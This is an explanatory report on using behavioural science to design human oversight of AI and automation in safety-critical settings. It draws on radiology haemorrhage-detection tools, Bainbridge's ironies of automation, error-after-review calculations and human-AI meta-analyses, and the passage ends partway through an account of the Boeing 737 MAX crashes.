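# Behavioural Insights as a Design Input for Human-Machine Interaction in Safety-Critical Systems

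## What are behavioural insights and human oversight?

A behavioural insight is an empirical finding about how people pay attention, judge, decide or act that a designer can use. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Behavioural insights matter in these systems because many of them now pair an AI with a person who has to notice when the AI goes wrong. Airline pilots, drivers of partly automated cars, control-room staff in nuclear plants and doctors who use diagnostic software all do this work.

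In radiology, for example, software can search a head-injury patient's CT scan for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and flag the scan if it finds signs of a bleed. Some products only alert a clinician and help put urgent scans first, a category that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits to "triage and notification". Others also draw an overlay on the suspicious area. With both types, a radiologist still reads the scan and writes the report. The US rule on triage software, as published by FindLaw, describes a device that does not remove any cases from the reading queue.

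Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested one commercial tool on 48,208 head scans, 3,136 of which showed a bleed. The tool flagged 81.5% of the scans with bleeds and correctly did not flag 97.4% of the others. Those percentages imply about 580 missed bleeds and 1,170 false alarms, so nearly a third of the flags were wrong and about one in 77 unflagged scans contained a bleed. The real number of misses may be higher, because the researchers judged the tool against radiologists' written reports, which would not include a bleed that the radiologist also missed.

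The tools are more likely to miss bleeds that are hard to see. Chavoshi and colleagues' tool found 95.9% of large bleeds and 75.2% of small ones. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) reports a test on 436 scans from one Seoul hospital. All four products found every larger bleed but missed between 17% and 35% of the small ones. Only 52 of those scans showed any bleed, so the percentages are rough.

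The radiologist in this arrangement is a reviewer, a person who checks individual AI outputs or proposed actions and accepts, changes or rejects them. An operator runs or continuously monitors a system and may have to take control of it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. (Usage varies. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from its data protection supervisor, applies "operator" to anyone with the training and authority to override an automated decision.)

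Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, and the false override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. A perfect reviewer would correct about 1,750 outputs and leave more than 46,000 unchanged, based on Chavoshi and colleagues' figures. This would be appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong.

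*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool with an overlay. Half trusted the software when it agreed with their own reading, and two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. A radiologist who trusts the software only when it agrees gets little help from it with bleeds they would have missed. Four of the 65 said they looked less carefully at scans the software had marked negative. The true figure could be larger, because people may not notice their own automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for themselves.

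Giving a good radiologist a decent tool does not reliably improve performance either. Cody Savage and colleagues tested a tool that flags bleeds on nearly 10,000 scans in everyday practice. *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, in Radiology Business, reported that the tool improved neither the radiologists' accuracy nor the speed of their reports on scans with bleeds. The study covered only one hospital and one tool from 2021, but nobody could have predicted its result from the software's accuracy alone.

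### Where behavioural insights come from

Human factors engineering designs equipment, tasks and workplaces around human abilities and limits. It developed during the Second World War, when psychologists asked why trained pilots kept making the same mistakes. Alphonse Chapanis, who worked for the US Army Air Forces, noticed that pilots who retracted the landing gear after touchdown had meant to move the flaps. The two controls sat side by side and felt alike. Giving each control a differently shaped knob resolved the confusion without any change to the pilots.

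People in this tradition watch work as it happens, or in a simulator, and they count errors, time tasks and measure workload. They try to fix the equipment or the task before they try to change the person. In *Considering human-machine interaction*, Sujan wants designers of health care AI to ask whether a tool adds to workload, whether staff still get to practise their skills, and whether it erodes situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Timing is a typical human factors concern. Seven of Del Gaizo's respondents complained that the software's output was late or missing when they needed it, a problem that a more accurate algorithm would not have solved.

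Cognitive psychologists work on a smaller scale, isolating a mental function such as attention or memory and measuring it through reaction times, detection rates and recall errors. Van Rooy (2023), in *Designing the interaction between humans and autonomous systems*, credits Donald Broadbent's research on selective attention with influencing how phones and other devices prioritise notifications. The idea of a mental model, a person's working understanding of how a device behaves, also comes from cognitive psychology.

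Signal detection theory is probably this tradition's most useful contribution to monitoring. It separates two things that a raw error count combines: how well someone can tell a real signal from noise, and how much evidence they need before reporting one. A radiologist who raises few false alarms may be good at recognising bleeds, or may simply need a lot of evidence before reporting one, and the remedies differ. Typical recommendations from this tradition include shorter monitoring periods, alerts that stand out from their background, and displays that require people to remember less.

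Behavioural economics studies how people make choices, especially how those choices shift when only their presentation changes. Van Rooy's best-known example is organ donation, where making people donors unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors. Much of the field rests on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Fast thinking relies on shortcuts that lead to regular biases, such as anchoring, which is relying too heavily on the first piece of information one sees. A flag that the radiologist sees before the images could act as an anchor. The usual recommendations are nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing options or changing incentives much, or cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's advice.

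Van Rooy recommends that designers start with behavioural economics because its findings are easier to apply than those of core psychology. This is reasonable, but much of the evidence concerns shoppers, savers and donors, who are expressing preferences, whereas someone reviewing an AI's output is answering a question that has a right answer. A default that makes "accept" easier will raise agreement with the AI whether its output is good or bad. Slow thinking is also a limited remedy because, as Van Rooy notes, stress and multitasking easily overwhelm it, and emergencies involve a lot of both.

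### What counts as human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Technology may support this work, which is often spread across an organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany.

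Oversight is "deliberate" only if someone assigns the work and trains the person who does it, so a nurse who happens to spot a software error is not exercising oversight in this sense. The group judges effectiveness by whether oversight prevents harm, so a signature that prevents none does not make oversight effective.

Standards for effective oversight vary in difficulty. The minimum is that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Finding individual errors among outputs that all look plausible is harder. The most demanding standard is that the person and the AI together outperform either alone, and the radiologists in Savage's study did not meet it.

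Gaube and colleagues separate a task from the oversight of that task, in a scheme that they also turned into a documentation template. In their worked example, the software and a radiologist read head scans together. Oversight may come from a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time. The roles can overlap. A reading radiologist who overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern to others both uses and oversees the software.

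### Approving a decision and correcting one

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their account of human involvement on what happens when the person does nothing. If a radiologist does nothing, no report goes out, because the process needs the radiologist's contribution. In a warehouse where robots move goods by themselves and a safety operator watches a dashboard, the robots carry on without the operator's input. Baum and Laux compare the person whose approval is a required step to a gate, and the person who can redirect a process that runs anyway to a switch. Engineers often call these positions "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", though not consistently.

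The difference between approving and supervising a system's actions can look small on paper. An approver must consent before the system acts, while a supervisor has a set time to object before it goes ahead. Older scales of automation place these arrangements at adjacent levels, but if the person does not respond, the first system stops and the second acts. Inattention therefore does different harm in each. A tired approver clicks "accept" without looking, whereas a tired supervisor does nothing. Because a careful supervisor also does nothing on most days, the lapse may stay hidden until an output is badly wrong.

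Baum and Laux reserve the term "oversight" for the corrective position. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, follow them and rightly add that approval given as a matter of routine is not oversight. Restricting the term is less convenient for designers, since a reviewer who must sign every report and an operator who watches an autopilot are both supposed to catch a machine's errors. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both positions, but warn that someone who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to judge it. The wider usage, in which both kinds of work can be oversight, fits the Dagstuhl definition.

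People can also correct a system before or after it acts, by setting limits in advance or by reviewing logs each week and adjusting it. A car's emergency brake acts too fast for any driver to correct. Baum and Laux point out that the only useful human influence in this case is over the settings that determine when the brake triggers.

### What an overseer needs

A person assigned to oversee a system is not necessarily able to do it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the aim of oversight and argue that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to achieve it.

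Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does not work, or if the workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The radiologist has the images, and perhaps the patient's history, but may not know that the software performs poorly on small bleeds.

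Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep undermines it, and the work itself can too. In their example, a person oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, and whoever designed the job is at fault because it is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk and give suitable weight to other people's interests. Ordinary incentives seem more likely than malice to undermine these intentions. In Del Gaizo's survey, 21 of the 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may accept an output when they doubt they could explain their objection to it.

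These conditions come from conceptual analysis informed by psychology, and no experiment has yet shown that the list is complete. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. For example, better training will not help someone whose stop button is disconnected. The list is therefore most useful for finding out why a particular arrangement fails.

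### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why designers so often create jobs that no one can do well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This is "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer has given little thought to supporting them. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

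Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time operators step in, so they need more skill than average. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the work by hand.

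Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace continuous human monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

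The company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, no one can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and automation that fails obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the underlying point that supervisors must be skilled to know what to look for.

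The worry about fading skill applies only partly to the radiologist, since they still read every scan. Bainbridge's description of the leftover work fits better, because the software handles large, obvious bleeds well and mainly misses small ones, which are also hard for people. Whether checking the software is an "impossible task" depends on whether the radiologist or the software reads scans better. In Savage's study, radiologists working alone outperformed the software working alone, so they had sound independent grounds for overruling it. A reviewer who reads scans less well than the software has much weaker grounds and needs some other way to tell which outputs to doubt.

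## How does a behavioural approach differ from a purely technical one?

If a hospital's radiologists miss too many bleeds even with software to help them, the hospital can look for better software or change how the radiologists work with it. Designers taking a purely technical approach concentrate on the machine and judge it by its own performance. In a behavioural approach, they judge the person and the machine together, by the errors that remain after the person has responded to the machine's output, so they have to predict that response, design for it and measure it.

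### The case for improving the machine

The most direct way to reduce harm from an AI's errors is to reduce the errors themselves, which leaves fewer for people to catch. A software update can also reach every hospital at once, whereas each new radiologist needs training.

Engineers can then add features that help people deal with the errors that remain. A calibrated confidence score matches how often the AI is right, so about nine in ten outputs scored at 90% are correct. Explanations, such as an overlay on the suspicious part of a scan, give a reviewer something to check. An alarm means the operator doesn't have to watch a display for hours, and a stop control lets them halt a process that has gone wrong. Together, these features give overseers much of the knowledge and the power to intervene that they need.

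If the machine still does better without the person, the technical answer is to remove the person. Even Bainbridge accepted this for failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water nuclear reactor. No operator can work out what is happening in that time, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

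Driverless taxis now offer large-scale evidence for full automation. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. The institute compared the software with human drivers, not with people supervising the same software, so its result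 supports replacing a driver but does not show whether a supervisor would make the robotaxi safer or less safe.

### The case for designing around the person

Optimising one component does not always optimise the whole system. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator who waits for an automatic alarm and then checks the evidence, as people do on flight decks and in power plant control rooms. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold, the amount of evidence that triggers it, to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In Sorkin and Woods's analysis, this setting does not give the best results for the operator and alarm together, because those results depend heavily on how the operator monitors. They calculated that designers could gain a lot by choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

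Suppose a more sensitive setting finds five more bleeds a month and adds 500 false alarms. The hospital may think five bleeds are worth the extra alarms. But if the radiologists get used to dismissing flags and check each one less carefully, they could miss more than five bleeds that the old setting would have flagged.

Van Rooy makes a related argument from psychology. As machines act more independently, working with them becomes more like cooperation, and designers need to know how people understand a machine's behaviour and whether they trust it. Interface designers have traditionally aimed for efficiency, effectiveness and ease of learning. Van Rooy wants them to also plan for biased judgement, mental workload and the learning of new skills.

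Someone flying a drone may anchor on the first altitude reading. Van Rooy suggests showing operators evidence that conflicts with their current view, or delaying the AI's prediction until they have thought about the case. Designers can manage workload by cutting unnecessary interruptions, and future systems might detect an operator's fatigue and adjust. Regular debriefings, simulations and training about biases could build skill. These measures don't make the AI more accurate, so they are worth adopting only if the person's response counts as part of the system's performance. That assumption is implicit in Van Rooy's argument and explicit in Sorkin and Woods's model.

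Van Rooy's paper is a review with proposals, and it does not test whether they work better than spending the same money on the algorithm. Some of the supporting studies come from distant fields such as property valuation and fisheries management. Van Rooy says the research is in its infancy and warns about side effects. People tend to dislike cognitive forcing because it takes effort, and it helps those motivated to think hard more than it helps others. Fatigue data could also be used as evidence of liability for an accident, which might give operators a reason to resist the monitoring. Van Rooy and Vaes (2024), in *Harmonizing human-AI synergy*, argue for using behavioural science in AI design more generally, to improve both safety and efficiency.

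The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) makes the broad claim that the drive for progress in AI has largely neglected human behaviour. The organisation specialises in behavioural science and so has an interest in that conclusion, but a review of safety-critical industries supports it. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) looked for peer-reviewed studies in which intended users worked with a real AI system or a prototype. Only 13 of their 481 search results qualified, eight of them from health care, though strict criteria and a search of only two databases may explain part of the shortage. Most of the 13 relied on subjective measures, such as questionnaires about trust, and a designer cannot work out from a trust score how many errors a human reviewer will miss.

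### Counting the errors after review

A short calculation shows what designers need to measure. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer has a catch rate of *h*, so they miss a share 1 − *h* of the AI's errors, and these missed errors make up *p*(1 − *h*) of all cases. The AI is right in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases, where a false override rate of *f* adds (1 − *p*)*f* new errors. The error rate after review, *e*, is the sum of the two:

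*e* = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *p*. Review removes *hp* and adds (1 − *p*)*f*, so it lowers the error rate only if *f* is below *hp*/(1 − *p*).

The following table applies the formula to 10,000 cases and a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of the AI's correct outputs.

| AI error rate (*p*) | Catch rate (*h*) | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
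|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 200 | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| 2% | 30% | 200 | 140 | 98 | 238 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 50 | 5 | about 100 | about 105 |

When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors reduces the total number of errors, but one who catches 30% increases it. With the better AI, even the 90% reviewer doubles the number of errors. Catching all 50 of the AI's errors would not be enough, because the reviewer would still add about 100 new ones. To improve on this AI, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 220 correct outputs.

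The table also shows that a technical improvement can achieve little if nothing else changes. Cutting the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.5% removes three-quarters of its errors, but with the 90% reviewer in place, the final error count falls only from 118 to about 105. An engineer could reasonably respond by removing the reviewer, which would leave 50 errors. A human factors specialist would first ask why the reviewer changes so many correct outputs. Perhaps the display hides the information that would settle a doubtful case.

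Designers need to estimate *h* by measuring how often the reviewer catches the AI's actual errors with the AI's output in view. They should not estimate it from how well the reviewer does alone, because a radiologist might find 90% of all bleeds but far fewer of the small ones that the software tends to miss.

### Severity and the cost of checking

The formula treats every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true in a safety-critical system. In the last row of the table, the reviewer corrects 45 errors and adds about 100. Leaving time aside, review is still worthwhile if the average corrected error would have done more than about 2.2 times as much harm as the average added one. This could easily be true if the reviewer mostly catches missed bleeds and the added errors mostly lead to an unnecessary second scan. But a reviewer can also dismiss a correct flag and send home a patient who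 is bleeding. Designers therefore need separate false override rates for "bleed" and "no bleed" outputs.

Checking also takes reviewers' time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the AI error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. This threshold is the average time needed to find an existing error, divided by the difference between the time lost later if the error is missed and the time needed to fix it now. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600, so checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

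Increasing the time lost to a missed error to 6,000 minutes lowers the threshold to about 0.08%. The worse a missed error is, the more accurate an AI has to be before it is reasonable to stop checking its work. This should also hold in safety-critical systems, although Lijo is writing about office work and few people would want to express a death in minutes.

### Why the catch rate changes

So far *h* has been a fixed number, but people may check less carefully as an AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same formula without false overrides, so review can never do harm in its model. The catch rate in that model depends on the reviewer's effort, which the employer cannot see.

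Yin and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. With simple schemes, such as a fixed payment per correct answer, the minimum pay is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so it would be four times as high for an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time as for one that is wrong 2% of the time. The minimum rises because a reviewer who accepts everything from the better AI is already right 99.5% of the time, and careful work can raise that by at most half a percentage point.

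The proposed remedy is to plant a small share of wrong outputs and pay a bonus for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors instead of how often the AI makes them. Bainbridge warned against a similar measure, arguing that operators would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate was artificially raised. A hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. The proof concerns rational workers who care about pay and effort. Pilots and doctors have other reasons to be careful, although they too have limited time.

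Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier identified this problem for a narrower set of payment schemes. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, their work suggests that an organisation could rationally delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The article also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to focus.

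Some experimental evidence suggests that people put in less effort when the AI is better. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI advice. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the advice blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved over time. Recruitment is very different from control-room work, but people in both have an incentive to save effort.

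A reviewer who checks less may be acting sensibly. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly weighs the costs lets errors through at the threshold rate, 0.85% in the example, whenever the AI's own error rate is above that threshold. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer's catch rate falls from about 92% to 58%, so the better AI saves time but leaves the final error rate unchanged. The exact result depends on how quickly extra checking time finds errors, and it drifts when Lijo changes that assumption. The model also leaves out cases where the reviewer wrongly overrides a correct AI output.

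Lijo then tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked drafts by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. As Lijo acknowledges, this is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that designers should test what reviewers believe about an AI's reliability as well as the reliability itself.

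### Comparing people, AI and the two together

Many experiments have measured how people perform with and without AI, and some have also measured the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers in a meta-analysis. It covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. The system updates itself as new studies appear, so the figures here are those from October 26, 2026.

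The analysis expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, which puts measures as different as test scores and completion times on one scale. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* here means people with AI did better than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 69% of people working alone.

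On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% CI 0.45 to 0.61). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allowed this second comparison. Both findings can be true because a person who usually follows a stronger AI does better than they would alone, but loses some of the AI's advantage whenever they wrongly overrule it.

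The same researchers had found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI combinations performed better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of humans or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so the 2026 result is close to an independent replication.

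In one experiment from the 2024 analysis, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73% by itself. In another, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that also scored 73% by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

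The overall figures from 2024 fit this explanation. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). These figures are averages, so they do not guarantee a gain in any particular workplace. The radiologists in Savage's study are a counterexample.

One feature that might explain why results varied (a moderator) was the type of task. In the 2024 analysis, human-machine combinations did worse than the better performer alone on tasks that involved choosing between options (*g* = −0.27). They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something (*g* = 0.19), although that gain could have been due to chance. Oversight mostly involves choosing, so the first result is more relevant to it.

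In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better, compared with both people alone and the better of the two, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations had made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger gains over people alone in 2026. Studies that divide the work or explain the output may also differ in other ways, such as task difficulty, so experiments that vary only the explanation are better evidence of whether it caused the improvement. The researchers also did not correct for the number of moderators they tested.

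### How far the meta-analyses apply

The negative result from 2026 is fairly robust, though it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers. Using AI agents adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent from a different company agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers. The second agent found no wrong numbers in the data it checked.

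The analysis's omissions are a bigger problem for safety-critical systems. The 2026 criteria excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so many conventional alarms and image classifiers would not qualify. They also excluded unpublished work and papers not in English. Results varied widely between experiments, so their average cannot predict what will happen in a particular control room. The scores combine accuracy, speed and creative quality, and do not separate the catch rate from the false override rate. An experiment with a few dozen cases per person is unlikely to include the rare failure that justifies having an operator.

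The baseline is also demanding because the researchers picked the better performer, human or AI, after seeing each experiment's results. A hospital deciding between a radiologist and an AI has to choose before it knows which will do better. Chance will sometimes have helped the winner, which probably makes combinations look a little worse than they are, especially in small experiments where the human and the AI were closely matched.

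### Redesign the job or remove the person?

The results are evidence against one common arrangement, in which an AI that is better than the person gives advice and the person always makes the final decision. More than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis left the final decision to a person, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The averages are poor evidence about better-designed combinations because researchers had tested so few of them. Vaccaro and colleagues called for better ways of combining people and AI.

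The review formula shows that the total number of errors could be lower if the same reviewer checked only cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Take the AI that makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, and suppose a filter could pick out 500 cases that contain 40 of those errors. If the reviewer from the table checks only those 500, with the same 90% catch rate and 1% false override rate, they catch 36 errors, miss four and add about five by overriding correct decisions. The other ten errors are in cases that nobody reviewed, so the total is about 19, compared with 50 for the AI alone and 105 when the reviewer checks everything.

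It is difficult to build a reliable filter for choosing when to use a person's answer instead of an AI's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to do this using the AI's confidence, on questions in areas such as reading, factual research and spotting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time, and the best combination of the two reached 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect filter would have raised the score to almost 78%.

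Xu and colleagues' filter failed because the AI's confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers. Calibration alone does not solve this. An AI that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer cannot use its score to identify which answers to doubt. One attempt to do better is learning to defer, which trains an AI to select the cases to pass to a person.

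People also received help with the questions on which the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions where the AI's suggestion was correct. People did not improve significantly on the questions it got wrong, which are the ones that matter for the catch rate. Splitting questions into parts, so that people handled the parts the AI was unsure about, helped with long reading passages but not with detecting deception.

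The participants were online volunteers, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Specialists might have been right more often when the AI was wrong, but a stronger AI would probably have made fewer errors for them to find.

Dividing the work creates its own problems. Bainbridge pointed out that giving people and machines the tasks each does best ignores how the two will work together and how people will keep their skills. If software handles all the easy scans, the radiologist gets only the hard ones, with less of the routine practice that helps in reading them. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automating whenever feasible is a poor rule and may reduce people's overall capacity to respond. In its experiments, measured performance supported leaving the final release of weapons to pilots. That result concerns one military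 task with the automation of the time, and a more capable system could change it.

On this evidence, removing the routine reviewer makes sense when the AI alone makes fewer errors than would remain after review, the errors on each side are about equally harmful, and no one can tell in advance which outputs to doubt. Emergency braking and other responses needed within a second are also strong candidates for removing the reviewer. Redesigning the job is more promising when errors cluster in recognisable cases, when the person has information that the AI lacks, or when a missed error is so much worse than a false override that even an imperfect reviewer prevents more harm than they cause. If measurements show that the person makes outcomes worse, the designer should be willing to remove them, so a behavioural approach can lead to full automation just as a technical one can.

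Lijo calculates that someone has to audit 352 outputs in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, the threshold for letting it work without review. If a missed error costs ten times as much, the number rises to about 3,600. The outputs have to come from the kind of work the AI will do, and the auditors have to be good at catching errors, because an error they miss will count as evidence that the AI is safe.

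## What have accidents shown about designers' assumptions?

Any design that keeps a person as the backup depends on a prediction about what that person will do when the machine fails. After an accident, investigators can sometimes find this prediction in the engineering documents and compare it with flight recorder data or in-car video. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has made this comparison for two airliner crashes, a death involving a self-driving test car, and several crashes of partly automated cars.

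### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and in both a false sensor reading had activated software called MCAS.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

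Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the extra force on the control column. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure that includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

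Boeing relied partly on these assumptions when it rated the failure "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating set the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator to assess the hazard. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. On the accident flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The airline crews therefore faced what looked like several problems, rather than the single one the simulator pilots had to diagnose.

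On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew used the trim switches to fully counter all but the last few of these movements. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them soon after the second automatic movement. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed the electric trim working again, which suggests someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

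A different Lion Air crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several automatic movements before they noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches. The captain then reconnected the motor, saw the problem return, disconnected it again and completed the flight with manual trim. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

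In a highly connected aircraft, one failure can set off alerts in several systems, and pilots then have to work out which procedure comes first. French investigators described a similar difficulty after the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the problem. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX's certification and what its crews experienced, and stressed that the recommendations were not an analysis of the pilots' actions.

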